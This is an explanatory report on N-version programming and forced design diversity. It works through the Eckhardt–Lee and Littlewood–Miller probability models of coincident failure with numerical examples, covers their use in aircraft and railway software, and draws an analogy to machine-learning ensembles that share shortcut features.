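# Forced diversity: why separately built programs and models fail together, and what training them to differ achieves

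## Redundant versions, voting and the assumption of independent failure

N-version programming is a method of making software more reliable. Several teams each write a complete program to the same specification, all the programs run on every input, and a small piece of logic, the voter, passes on the output that most of them agree on. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed the method with L. Chen in 1977. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection among its later uses. The method works only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs. If most of them make the same mistake on the same input, the voter passes it on. Combining the predictions of several machine-learning models has the same limitation.

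Hardware engineers have long fitted spare components, because a part and its spare seldom wear out at the same time. Software does not wear out, but a program that mishandles an input will do so again whenever exactly the same conditions recur, and so will every copy of it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, therefore describe different code as the natural defence against design faults. Copies can still help with some faults. The paper cites records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two copies of the software on loosely coupled machines and survived 82% of the failures that software caused. Many of those failures arose only in particular states of the operating system, and the two machines were not in the same state at the same time. Copies do not protect against a fault that depends on the input alone.

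### Versions, demands and failures

The protection system of a nuclear reactor stands by until the plant drifts into a dangerous state, then must shut the reactor down. A *version* is one complete program that a team has built to a given specification, here the program that decides whether to shut down. A *demand* is one situation that a version must handle, here one dangerous episode, including all the temperatures, pressures and flow rates that the sensors report during it. The *demand profile* gives the probability of each demand in use. At one plant, for example, a slow leak may be a hundred times as likely as a burst pipe.

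The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that a version or a whole system fails on a random demand from the demand profile. It equals the sum of the probabilities of the demands that the version or system mishandles. If a version fails only on slow leaks with a certain valve stuck (probability 0.0007) and on one kind of power dip (0.0003), its pfd is 0.001. The program handles a given demand the same way every time, but nobody knows which demand will come next. One program can have different pfds at two plants because their demand profiles can differ. At the Sizewell B reactor in England, the original target for the main software protection system was a pfd of 0.0001, and the regulator accepted 0.001 after a later study found the risk would still be tolerable.

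A *coincident failure* happens when two or more versions fail on the same demand, as when two shutdown programs both leave the reactor running although the coolant is too hot. The term applies whatever caused the failures. Knight and Leveson point out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that versions can fail together because of faults that look unrelated and sit in different parts of the code.

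A *1-out-of-2 system* fails only if both of its versions fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, give the example of a reactor with two channels, one using temperature readings and the other pressure readings, either of which can trigger a shutdown. The system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) can never exceed that of its better channel. However, a false alarm from either channel also stops the plant, so the arrangement suits tasks in which stopping is safe.

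An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a majority vote is more useful there. A *2-out-of-3 system* has three versions, follows the majority and fails if at least two of them fail. For example, three programs each compute a rudder position, and the voter passes on the value that at least two of them produce. Some advocates of N-version programming objected to this way of counting failures, because two versions can fail with different wrong answers, leaving the voter with no majority and no output. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed, since otherwise a program that aborted on every run would count as perfectly reliable.

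Voting also needs outputs that a machine can compare. In Bishop's example of a railway interlocking, the system that keeps trains off conflicting routes, holding the first train and letting the second pass is as correct as doing the reverse. Two correct programs may choose differently, and a voter could combine parts of their answers into a dangerous one. Designers therefore add points where all versions must agree before continuing, but each point reduces the teams' freedom to write different programs.

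### What independence would buy

Suppose that two versions, A and B, each have a pfd of 0.001 and that their failures are statistically independent, meaning that a failure of A says nothing about whether B fails. The probability that both fail on the same demand is then the product of the two:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

If versions failed independently, two programs that each fail once in a thousand demands would make a 1-out-of-2 system that fails once in a million. A 2-out-of-3 system fails when exactly two versions fail, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do. If each version has pfd p, the system's pfd would be 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.000003 when p is 0.001.

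Independence would also have reduced the testing needed to show that a system is very reliable. To be 99% confident that a program's pfd is no worse than 0.001, testers must see it handle about 4,600 random demands without failure, since a program with a pfd of 0.001 would pass that test only about 1% of the time (0.999 to the power 4,600 is about 0.01). A pfd of 0.0001 takes about 46,000 demands, and Littlewood and colleagues report that the Sizewell system went through a test of that size. A pfd of 0.000001 would take about 4.6 million. If testers could assume that two versions fail independently, they could instead test each to 0.001 and multiply the two figures.

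The chance that A and B fail together depends on how often B fails on the demands that A fails on. If their failures are independent, B fails on those demands at a rate of 0.001, the same as on any other demands. The last column of the table shows the result if B instead fails on one in ten of them.

| pfd of each version | 1-out-of-2, independent failures | 2-out-of-3, independent failures | 1-out-of-2, B fails on a tenth of A's failures |
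|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000003 | 0.00001 |

If versions fail independently, the gain from adding a second one grows as the versions improve, from a hundredfold in the top row to ten thousandfold in the bottom row. The gain stays at tenfold, however good the versions are, when they share a tenth of their failures. Bishop measures the departure from independence with a dependency factor, which is the actual rate of coincident failure divided by the rate expected under independence. In the middle row of the last column, the factor is 100. A factor of 1,000 there would mean that B fails on every demand on which A fails, so it adds nothing. The factor can also fall below 1, which is better than independence because the versions fail together less often.

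Bishop also offers an argument for using several versions that holds even if all faulty versions share the same faults. It counts only fault-free versions. If each version has probability q of being fault-free, a set of three contains a fault-free majority with probability q²(3 − 2q). At q = 0.9 that is 0.97, so the chance of lacking a fault-free majority is about 3%, compared with a 10% chance that a single version is faulty. At q = 0.5 it is 0.5, so by this measure three versions are no better than one. The calculation still assumes that each team's chance of writing a fault-free program is independent of whether the other teams do so.

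### Two meanings of "independent"

Littlewood and colleagues complain that writers on the subject use "independent" too freely, both for teams that do not communicate and for failures that are statistically independent. A manager can isolate the teams by giving them separate offices and forbidding them to talk, but only measuring the finished programs' failures can establish whether those failures are statistically independent under a given demand profile.

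Avizienis called it the "fundamental conjecture" of N-version programming that separate programming efforts would assure a low probability of similar errors in two or more versions. Knight and Leveson objected that a "low probability" cannot be tested without a number. They instead tested statistical independence, which can be tested and which some practitioners were assuming. They rejected it after an experiment with 27 separately written versions of one program.

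Putting teams in separate offices removes only one way a mistake can spread between them. The teams still work from the same specification, so any omission or ambiguity in it reaches all of them, and Bishop names this as the primary source of common faults. Corrections that the project's managers send to every team can also spread a mistake. The problem itself also has the same difficult cases for every team.

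A manager can let the teams choose their own methods and hope that ordinary differences between people will lead them to make different mistakes. *Forced diversity* instead means requiring the versions to be built with different methods, such as different programming languages, algorithms or development tools. It is hard to tell whether this helps. A rule about programming languages changes how people work and therefore the programs they write, but it affects the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) only if it also changes the demands on which the programs fail. In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues wrote that managers had no well-founded guidance on which of these requirements work best.

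### Diverse software in aircraft and railways

Airbus uses two types of flight control computer on each of its fly-by-wire aircraft, beginning with the A320, which entered service in 1988. According to the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, the two types differ in specification and software, and on the A380 in processor too, and the secondary type is deliberately simpler. Inside each computer, a command channel and a monitoring channel run different software. If their results diverge too far, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The engineers report two flights on which having two types of computer helped, but hardware caused the trouble both times, so these flights are weak evidence about software. They also report that as the number of electronics suppliers shrank, two design teams choosing parts separately became more and more likely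 to pick some of the same ones. Airbus therefore gave up some of the isolation between the teams and had them agree to use different parts.

Railway signalling is the other main user of diverse software, and its on-or-off signals make voting easy. The certification of the Airbus aircraft did not rely on the diversity of their software. DO-178B, the American guideline for airborne software, does not require diversity. According to a passage of the guideline reproduced in a National Academies Press text, the degree of dissimilarity, and so of protection, is not usually measurable. By 2001 nobody had reported a catastrophic failure from a software design fault in a system of this kind. Littlewood and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that diversity helps, since good single versions might have done as well.

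Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because teams that must stay apart cannot talk freely with the engineers who write the requirements. Boeing regarded that conversation as an important defence against errors in the requirements, which would make every version that met them wrong. The company put its redundancy into hardware instead. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple computing systems, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths, and the redundant processors were of different makes.

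### Trained models as versions

A *classifier* is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories. In machine learning, a training procedure produces the classifier's rule, so no programmer writes it. The procedure takes examples labelled with the correct category and adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the classifier's answers match the labels. An *ensemble* is a group of trained models whose predictions are combined by averaging or majority vote. Each model corresponds to a version, each input to a demand, and the pfd to the model's error rate on the inputs it will receive in use. Three classifiers with a majority vote are a 2-out-of-3 system.

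Suppose engineers train a classifier on a plant's records to tell dangerous states from safe ones. In every dangerous state on record, the coolant was too hot. A backup pump was also running, because operators switched it on at the first sign of trouble and never otherwise. A rule based on temperature and a rule based on the pump therefore fit the records equally well. The pump is a *shortcut feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in later use. If new operators leave the pump off when the coolant overheats, a combination absent from the training data, a classifier that relies on the pump will miss the danger. Testing on held-out records from the same period would not reveal the problem, because the pump was running in those dangerous states too.

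Suppose we train three such classifiers on the same records, each from different random starting values. They exchange no information during training, so they are as isolated as three separate teams of programmers. But if the pump is the easier pattern to learn, all three may settle on it, and their majority vote will be wrong whenever the pump is off.

Software engineers and machine-learning researchers therefore face the same question of how to produce versions whose failures overlap little, without making each version so much worse that the gain disappears.

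## The Eckhardt–Lee model: why independently written versions fail together

Two teams that never speak to each other can still write programs that tend to fail on the same demands. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained this with a probability model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. The model only requires some demands to be harder to program for than others, even if no information leaks between the teams and the specification contains no mistakes. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, when interest in redundant software came largely from life-critical uses such as flight control. They published a journal version, *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*, in December of the same year.

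### Drawing a demand and drawing a program

The model treats the next demand, X, as a random draw from the demand profile. It also treats the writing of a program as a random draw, because nobody can predict exactly which program a team will deliver.

The second draw is less familiar. If the same project were run again with the same specification and tools, the team would probably write a somewhat different program with somewhat different faults. Eckhardt and Lee imagine either the real population of programmers who could take on the job or a long series of repetitions of the project. Each possible program has some probability of being the one delivered. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, notes that the set of possible programs is finite because every program has to fit into some computer's memory. Nobody could list them all, but the argument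 doesn't depend on doing so. A *method*, meaning a way of developing versions, is a probability distribution over these programs.

A finished program either always fails on a demand x or never does. If its response also depends on its internal state, Salako counts that state as part of the demand.

The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn at random from the method fails on demand x. If a thousand teams wrote programs by the same method and 300 failed on x, θ(x) would be about 0.3. Eckhardt and Lee called this quantity the "intensity of coincident errors". The name "difficulty function" comes from Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). A demand can be difficult in this sense because the physics is awkward, a sentence in the specification is ambiguous, or the testing tools seldom reach that case.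 If the method changes, θ(x) may change.

Since a program's pfd adds up the probabilities of the demands on which it fails, the average pfd over all the programs that the method might produce is the average difficulty over the demand profile:

mean pfd = E[θ] = sum over all x of Q(x) × θ(x)

Here Q(x) is the probability of demand x, and E[ ] denotes an average over the demand profile.

### The probability that both versions fail

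Suppose that teams A and B each draw a program from the same method, and that neither draw affects the other. Consider a single demand x. A's program fails on it with probability θ(x), and so does B's. Because the draws are independent, the probability that both fail on x is the product:

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

On a fixed demand, then, the two versions fail independently. If we know the demand, learning that A's program fails on it tells us nothing about whether B's does. Littlewood and colleagues remark that this is a strong reading of "independent development", and that supporters of diverse software might regard it as an ideal that no real project reaches.

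In use, the demand is not fixed. To get the probability that both versions fail on a random demand, we average θ(x)² over the demand profile:

P(both fail) = sum over all x of Q(x) × θ(x)² = E[θ²]

If the versions failed independently on random demands, the answer would be the product of their mean pfds, E[θ]². The difference between the average of a square and the square of an average is the variance, Var(θ), which measures how widely θ spreads around its mean. Therefore:

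P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

A variance cannot be negative, so on average the two versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The excess equals the variance of the difficulty.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Either coin alone lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, where independence would give 0.25. The coins don't influence each other, but they are tossed under the same condition, just as two programs receive the same demand.

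Dividing P(both fail) by A's mean pfd gives the chance that B fails on a demand that has already defeated A:

P(B fails, given that A fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

The second term appears because an operator who sees only that A has failed can infer that the demand was probably hard, and B is also more likely to fail on a hard demand. An operator who already knew the demand would learn nothing more about its difficulty from A's failure.

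The variance is zero only if θ(x) has the same value on every demand that can occur. Anyone who multiplies two pfds is therefore assuming that all demands are equally difficult. With a mean pfd of 0.001, every demand, routine or unusual, would have to make one program in a thousand fail. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, since nearly all programs handle most inputs correctly and failures are concentrated on the remaining few.

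Versions can also be far from independent when every demand has low difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty functions, so they invented one they considered reasonable. In their function, about 99% of demands cause no program to fail, and no demand causes more than 10% of programs to fail. The mean pfd is about 0.0002. A majority-voting system with a pfd below one in a billion would need five versions if failures were independent, but seventeen with this difficulty function.

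Later writers sometimes give a narrower cause. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of programs written by AI, attributes the result to ambiguous or incomplete specifications, which programmers with similar training misread in the same way. Shared misreadings are one way a demand becomes difficult, but the proof uses only the variation in θ. It would hold even for a perfect specification if some cases were harder to get right than others.

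### An example with five demands

Littlewood and colleagues give a small invented example with only five possible demands. A team given the specification will write one of four possible programs, most likely program 3 and least likely program 1.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the demand, Q(x) | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 (probability 0.1) | works | fails | works | fails | works |
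| Program 2 (probability 0.2) | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program 3 (probability 0.4) | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program 4 (probability 0.3) | works | works | works | works | fails |
| Difficulty, θ(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both of two versions fail, θ(x)² | 0 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

To find θ(x), add up the probabilities of the programs that fail in that column. Programs 1, 2 and 3 fail on x₄, so θ(x₄) = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. To find the mean pfd, weight each difficulty by the probability of its demand:

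0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058

The same sum with the squared difficulties gives the chance that both of two versions fail:

0.001 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.36 + 0.0045 × 0.49 + 0.0005 × 0.09 = 0.0037

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.0058², or about 0.0000336. The true probability is 110 times as large, and almost all of it comes from the variance term. A 1-out-of-2 system here removes only about a third of a single version's failures.

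By the conditional formula, B fails on 0.0037 / 0.0058, or about 64%, of the demands that defeat A. The rate is this high because x₃ and x₄ make up 0.85% of all demands but about 96% of those that defeat A, and each of them defeats most of the programs that B's team might have written.

### Majority voting

On a fixed demand the versions fail independently, so the earlier formula for a 2-out-of-3 system holds with θ in place of p. It simplifies to 3θ² − 2θ³. Averaging over the demand profile gives the system's mean pfd:

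P(majority fails) = E[3θ² − 2θ³]

Eckhardt and Lee prove the corresponding formula for any odd number of versions. Littlewood and colleagues' example covers only two versions, so the following figures for three are calculated from their table.

| | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails, θ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Majority of three fails, 3θ² − 2θ³ | 0.028 | 0.648 | 0.784 | 0.216 |
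| Change due to voting | −0.072 | +0.048 | +0.084 | −0.084 |

Weighting the middle row by the probabilities of the demands gives a failure probability of 0.0063 for a majority vote of three versions. A single version fails with probability 0.0058, so the vote is worse on average. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail with probability about 0.0001.

Voting helps on a demand that defeats fewer than half of the possible programs, because the majority is then usually right. On a demand that defeats more than half, the majority is usually wrong and outvotes any correct program. The two effects are symmetric around one half, so voting lowers the chance of failure by 0.084 at a difficulty of 0.3 and raises it by the same amount at 0.7. In the example, x₄, with difficulty 0.7, is nine times as likely as x₅, with difficulty 0.3, so the harm far outweighs the benefit. Voting brings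 no benefit on the very common demand x₁, because every program already handles it.

Eckhardt and Lee use this symmetry to derive a condition under which an odd number of versions that vote is on average at least as reliable as one version. For every range of difficulties above one half, such as 0.6 to 0.8, demands in the mirror-image range below one half, here 0.2 to 0.4, must be at least as probable. The condition always holds when no demand causes more than half of the possible programs to fail. Voting can still help in some cases that violate the condition.

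The test is much simpler for components that fail independently. A majority vote helps if each component's pfd is below 0.5, and adding more components then helps further. This test does not carry over to software. In the five-demand example, the mean pfd of 0.0058 is far below 0.5, yet voting still does harm. Adding versions does not help either. With five versions the system's pfd would be about 0.0066, and with very many it would approach 0.0085, the total probability of x₃ and x₄, because the majority would get both wrong every time.

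Eckhardt and Lee also constructed milder cases. In one, the system's pfd falls as versions are added, up to seven, and then rises, but it always stays below that of a single version. They described the case in which voting is worse than one version as perhaps highly unlikely, and a demand that defeats most competent teams may well be rare. But designers cannot rule that case out without measurements.

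A 1-out-of-2 system escapes this problem, since its pfd can never exceed that of its better version.

### Using the model on a real project

Engineers cannot observe the difficulty function in a real project. To estimate θ(x) for even one demand, they would need many programs written separately to the same specification, and a two-version project has only two. Littlewood and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate the variance from experiments that produce many versions, but that a new development offers no such sample. The formula therefore shows that multiplying two pfds of 0.001 is unjustified, but it doesn't give the number that should replace 0.000001, so the engineers have to test the pair itself.

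The results are also averages over all the programs that could be written, most of which never were. In the five-demand example, the table implies that in 42% of projects one team would write program 4 and the other a different program, and the two versions would never fail together. In 36% of projects, each team would write program 2 or program 3, which fail on the same demands, so the second version would add nothing and the pair would have a pfd of 0.0085. No pair has the average pfd of 0.0037. Eckhardt and Lee also point out that two particular versions that never fail together do not show that the method produces independent or better-than-independent versions, just as two heads in two tosses do not show that a coin is biased.

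A regulator wants to know how likely the system under review is to meet its target, which an average cannot show. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a second version only halves the mean pfd, from 0.001 to 0.0005, while the pfd that engineers can claim with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001. This could happen if the better versions share their faults while the extra faults of the poorer ones differ from version to version. In that case diversity would be valuable mainly as protection against an unusually bad version.

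The model also assumes that the teams' draws do not influence each other. Salako examines reasons to doubt this, including the messages that managers send to every team. Suppose, for illustration, that managers send out a misleading clarification in half of all projects, and that it raises each version's chance of failing on some demand from 0.2 to 0.6. Each version then fails on that demand with probability 0.4 overall. Two versions both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.20, compared with 0.16 for independent draws. The variance argument now applies within a single demand, because the chance of failure varies between projects, so versions fail together more often than Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts.

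In the extreme case, both versions come from a single draw. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checking procedures for a satellite catalogue that both imported the same table of constants, so no input could make them disagree about a status code. If the table is wrong about a demand, both procedures fail on it, so the probability of a joint failure is θ(x) instead of θ(x)².

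Keeping teams apart may not always be best, however. Salako notes that teams who talk may correct each other's misunderstandings, which makes each version better even as the versions become more alike. Debugging involves a similar trade-off, which the original model leaves out because it describes the finished programs at a single point in time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model to versions that improve through testing, and examines how much diversity may be lost as each version becomes more reliable.

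Eckhardt and Lee's model also assumes that both teams use the same method, so they find the same demands difficult. Littlewood and Miller gave each team its own method and difficulty function, which replaces the variance in the formula with a covariance that can be negative.

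## The Littlewood–Miller model: what changes when the methods differ

Two teams that work in different ways may find different demands difficult. Bev Littlewood of City University London and Douglas Miller of George Mason University built this possibility into Eckhardt and Lee's model in 1989. A method is still a probability distribution over the programs a team might write, but the two teams now have different distributions. A program that method A often produces may be rare under method B, or even impossible, for example if B's rules forbid its programming language.

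Each method therefore has its own difficulty function, θA(x) for method A and θB(x) for method B.

### The covariance formula

One version comes from each method, and neither draw affects the other. On a fixed demand x the two versions fail independently, as before:

P(both fail on x) = θA(x) × θB(x)

Averaging over the demand profile gives the probability that both fail on a random demand:

P(both fail) = sum over all x of Q(x) × θA(x) × θB(x) = E[θAθB]

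To compare this with independence, we need the covariance of the two difficulty functions. On each demand, take the amount by which θA differs from its own mean and the amount by which θB differs from its own mean, and multiply them. The covariance is the average of these products:

Cov(θA, θB) = E[(θA − E[θA]) × (θB − E[θB])] = E[θAθB] − E[θA]E[θB]

Rearranging gives Littlewood and Miller's formula:

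P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

If both teams use the same method, θA and θB are equal and the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which cannot be negative because it is an average of squares. When the methods differ, the covariance is an average of products of two different quantities, and the product is negative on any demand that is harder than average for one method and easier than average for the other. If the negative products outweigh the positive ones, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

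The chance that B fails on a demand that has already defeated A changes in the same way:

P(B fails, given that A fails) = E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) / E[θA]

A's failure is still a sign that the demand was hard for method A. If the covariance is positive, the demand was probably hard for method B too, but if it is negative, A's failure makes B's failure less likely.

According to the abstract of the 1989 paper, "better than independent failure behavior" is theoretically possible, so it would be wrong to cite the paper as proof that separately written versions must fail together more often than chance would predict. Salako writes that failure correlation is inevitable in this model too, but he means correlation of either sign, and his next lines discuss the negative case. Even that wording is slightly too strong, because the covariance can also be zero, for instance whenever every demand is equally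 hard for one of the two methods.

### Two methods in the five-demand example

Littlewood and colleagues use their five-demand example for only one method, called A here. Methods B and C below are hypothetical additions, with figures calculated for this report.

Suppose a team using method B writes program 1 with probability 0.9, one of programs 2 and 3 with probability 0.1, and never program 4. Program 1 fails on x₂ and x₄, while programs 2 and 3 fail on x₃ and x₄, so θB is 0.9 on x₂, 0.1 on x₃ and 1 on x₄.

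| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the demand, Q(x) | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Difficulty under method A, θA(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Difficulty under method B, θB(x) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| One version from each method, both fail, θA(x) × θB(x) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0 |

The mean pfd under method B is the same as under method A:

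0.001 × 0.9 + 0.004 × 0.1 + 0.0045 × 1 = 0.0058

Weighting the last row of the table by the probabilities of the demands gives the chance that a version from A and a version from B both fail:

0.001 × 0.09 + 0.004 × 0.06 + 0.0045 × 0.7 = 0.00348

The next table compares this mixed pair, AB, with two versions from A and with two versions from B. If the versions failed independently, the figure would be 0.0000336 in all three cases.

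| Pair | Both fail | Chance that one fails when the other has failed |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.0037 | 64% |
| AB | 0.00348 | 60% |
| BB | 0.00535 | 92% |

The mixed pair has the lowest joint failure probability of the three, 0.00348, but this is only about 6% better than AA. The two methods differ a good deal on x₂ and x₃, but x₄ is hard for both and contributes 0.00315 of the total. Every program that method B can produce fails on x₄, so the second program would have to come from a different method to give any protection there. The covariance is 0.00345, almost the whole of the joint failure probability.

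The joint failure probability is zero only if the second method's versions fail solely on demands where versions from A never fail. In this example the only such demand is x₁. Suppose that method C produces a fifth program, which fails only on x₁, with probability 0.00586, and otherwise produces a fault-free program. Its mean pfd is 0.99 × 0.00586, which is again 0.0058. A version from A and a version from C never fail together, so the covariance is −0.0000336, which exactly cancels the product of the two means.

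Method C is not a realistic way of writing software, because its faulty program mishandles 99% of all demands and any tester would reject it within minutes. It is useful here because it separates the gain from reaching independence from the gain from doing better than independence. Two versions from method C would fail together with probability 0.000034, close to the probability for independent failures, because θC hardly varies over the demands that make up 99% of use. Replacing one version in an AA pair with a version from C therefore reduces the joint failure probability by 0.0037, and less than one hundredth of that reduction comes from doing better than independence.

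A joint failure probability cannot fall below zero, so for any two methods the covariance can never be lower than −E[θA]E[θB]. If both methods have a mean pfd of 0.001 and the covariance is zero, the pair fails together on average once in a million demands. The lowest possible covariance reduces this to zero, and the highest raises it to one in a thousand.

### Why a mixed pair beats the average of the unmixed pairs

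In the example AB has a lower joint failure probability than either AA or BB. Other pairs of methods can give a different ranking, but AB can never be worse than the average of the other two. The proof starts from the fact that a square cannot be negative:

0 ≤ E[(θA − θB)²] = E[θA²] + E[θB²] − 2E[θAθB]

E[θA²] is the probability that both versions of an AA pair fail, E[θB²] is the same for BB, and E[θAθB] is the same for AB. Moving the last term to the left and halving gives:

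P(both fail, AB) ≤ ½ × [P(both fail, AA) + P(both fail, BB)]

Salako credits the first statement and proof of this inequality to his supervisor, Lorenzo Strigini. Littlewood and Miller had proved the special case that when AA and BB are equally reliable, the mixed pair is at least as reliable as either.

The proof also shows that the mixed pair's probability of joint failure is lower than the average for AA and BB by half of E[(θA − θB)²], the mean squared difference between the two difficulty functions. In the example, the mean squared difference is 0.00209 and the average for AA and BB is 0.004525, so the mixed pair's probability is 0.004525 − 0.00209/2 = 0.00348, as before.

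Salako applies the inequality to an assessor who has no reason to prefer one method, perhaps because one is more reliable and the other cheaper, or because nobody has evidence about either. Such a person might decide by tossing a coin. If the manager tosses once and gives both teams the winning method, the joint failure probability in the example averages 0.0045. If each team tosses its own coin, it averages 0.0040. If the manager instead gives each team a different method without a toss, it is 0.0035. Each change lowers the probability by the same amount, a quarter of E[(θA − θB)²].

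When each team tosses its own coin to choose a method, the result is an Eckhardt–Lee model with the difficulty function (θA + θB)/2. This plan represents teams that a manager keeps apart but leaves free to choose, so comparing it with the last plan compares unforced with forced diversity. Forced diversity does better because it prevents both teams from choosing the same method. This result depends on the teams being equally likely to choose either method. If one method were clearly better and nearly every team would pick it anyway, forcing one team to use the other could make the pair worse.

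Equal quality has to mean equal quality of the pairs. Littlewood and colleagues write that a 1-out-of-2 system will always be more reliable under different methods than under a single one, "keeping the version reliabilities fixed". If this means only that the two methods have the same mean pfd, it is too strong. Take two awkward demands, each with probability 0.01, and let every other demand be easy. Method A fails on them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and method B with probabilities 1 and 0, so each has a mean pfd of 0.01. The joint failure probabilities are:

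- AA: 0.01 × 0.36 + 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0052
- AB: 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.006
- BB: 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.01

The mixed pair fails less often than the average of AA and BB (0.0076), but more often than AA, because method B concentrates its failures on the demand that A also finds harder. A manager who knew only that the two methods produce equally good single versions could not rule this out.

### Choosing inputs and choosing programs

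The 1989 paper also points out that Eckhardt and Lee's model treats the choice of a demand and the choice of a program in the same way. In the table of the original example, the average of a column, weighted by the probabilities of the programs, is the difficulty of a demand, and the average of a row, weighted by the probabilities of the demands, is the pfd of a program. Under method A, the pfds of programs 1 to 4 are 0.0055, 0.0085, 0.0085 and 0.0005, and their weighted mean is 0.0058, the same as the mean difficulty.

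Eckhardt and Lee's result is about two programs that meet one demand. Swapping rows and columns gives a result about one program that meets two demands, drawn separately from the demand profile:

P(one program fails on both demands) = (mean pfd)² + Var(pfd)

Here the variance measures how much the pfd differs between the programs that the method might produce. An unknown program that fails once is probably one of the poorer programs, so it can be expected to fail more often in future. In the example, a program that has failed once fails on the next demand with probability 0.0080, compared with 0.0058 for a program with no record. This effect is much weaker than the one between versions, because even the worst program fails on fewer than 1% of demands, whereas 70% of programs fail on x₄.

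Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, states both results for hardware, with operating environments in place of demands. Two pumps of the same design may both fail to start because conditions are harsh. One pump may fail in two different environments because that particular pump is weak. He notes that the second result makes sense only if repair returns the pump to its earlier state. Programs don't need this condition because failing does not wear them out.

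The roles of programs and demands can also be exchanged in the model with two methods. A second method changes the probabilities of the programs, and a second demand profile likewise changes the probabilities of the demands. If one program is installed at two plants that meet different emergencies, the probability that it fails on both a random demand at one plant and a random demand at the other is the product of its mean pfds at the two plants, plus the covariance of its two pfds over the programs that the team might have written. This covariance is positive if programs that are poor at one plant tend to be poor at the other, as will often happen, but it can be negative if the faults that matter at the two plants tend to appear in different programs.

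### A method as a sequence of decisions

So far we have treated a method as a distribution without explaining where the distribution comes from. Littlewood and Miller try to make "different methods" precise by treating a method as a sequence of decisions, such as choosing a programming language, then a design, then a way of testing. They show that when these decisions differ, the finished versions are likely to behave differently.

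Salako develops the idea in more detail by dividing a project into activities such as writing a specification, coding and debugging. Each activity has an uncertain outcome that affects the probabilities of later outcomes, and the final outcome is the program the team delivers. Once some outcomes are known, the project has a difficulty function that depends on them. Averaging over everything still undecided gives the difficulty function for the whole project.

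Consider a single decision, between two languages that teams choose equally often. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain demand defeats 10% of the programs in one language and 50% of the programs in the other. If the choice is open, the difficulty of the demand is 0.3. The probability that two versions both fail on it depends on how the teams settle the decision:

| Choice of language | Both versions fail on the demand |
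|---|---|
| Both teams use the same language, chosen at random | ½ × (0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.13 |
| Each team chooses at random | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| The teams must use different languages | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

The ranking is the same for any two unequal difficulties, so in this simple case making the decision differently is always better than choosing at random. If the two languages were equally error-prone on every demand, all three rows would be equal and the rule about languages would achieve nothing, which is why the claim about decisions needs the word "likely".

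Several decisions together are harder to judge than one. Littlewood and colleagues consider two languages and two test methods, which can form four combinations. They point out that a manager who knows how much the languages differ and how much the test methods differ does not thereby know how much the combinations differ. One reason is that a later decision can undo the effect of an earlier one. Suppose programmers in the second language make more mistakes with very large numbers, but the second test method is especially good at finding them. A team that uses both may then deliver programs that fail on much the same demands as those of a team that uses neither.

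### The sign of the covariance in data

Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from two existing sets of programs. (A correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so it has the same sign.) The correlation was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment but negative in data from an error-seeding experiment, in which John Knight and Paul Ammann deliberately put faults into programs. Littlewood and colleagues report both results in a footnote, call the negative case rather contrived, and accept it only as proof that a negative correlation can occur. Faults that researchers plant may not fall where programmers' own mistakes do, so the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary projects.

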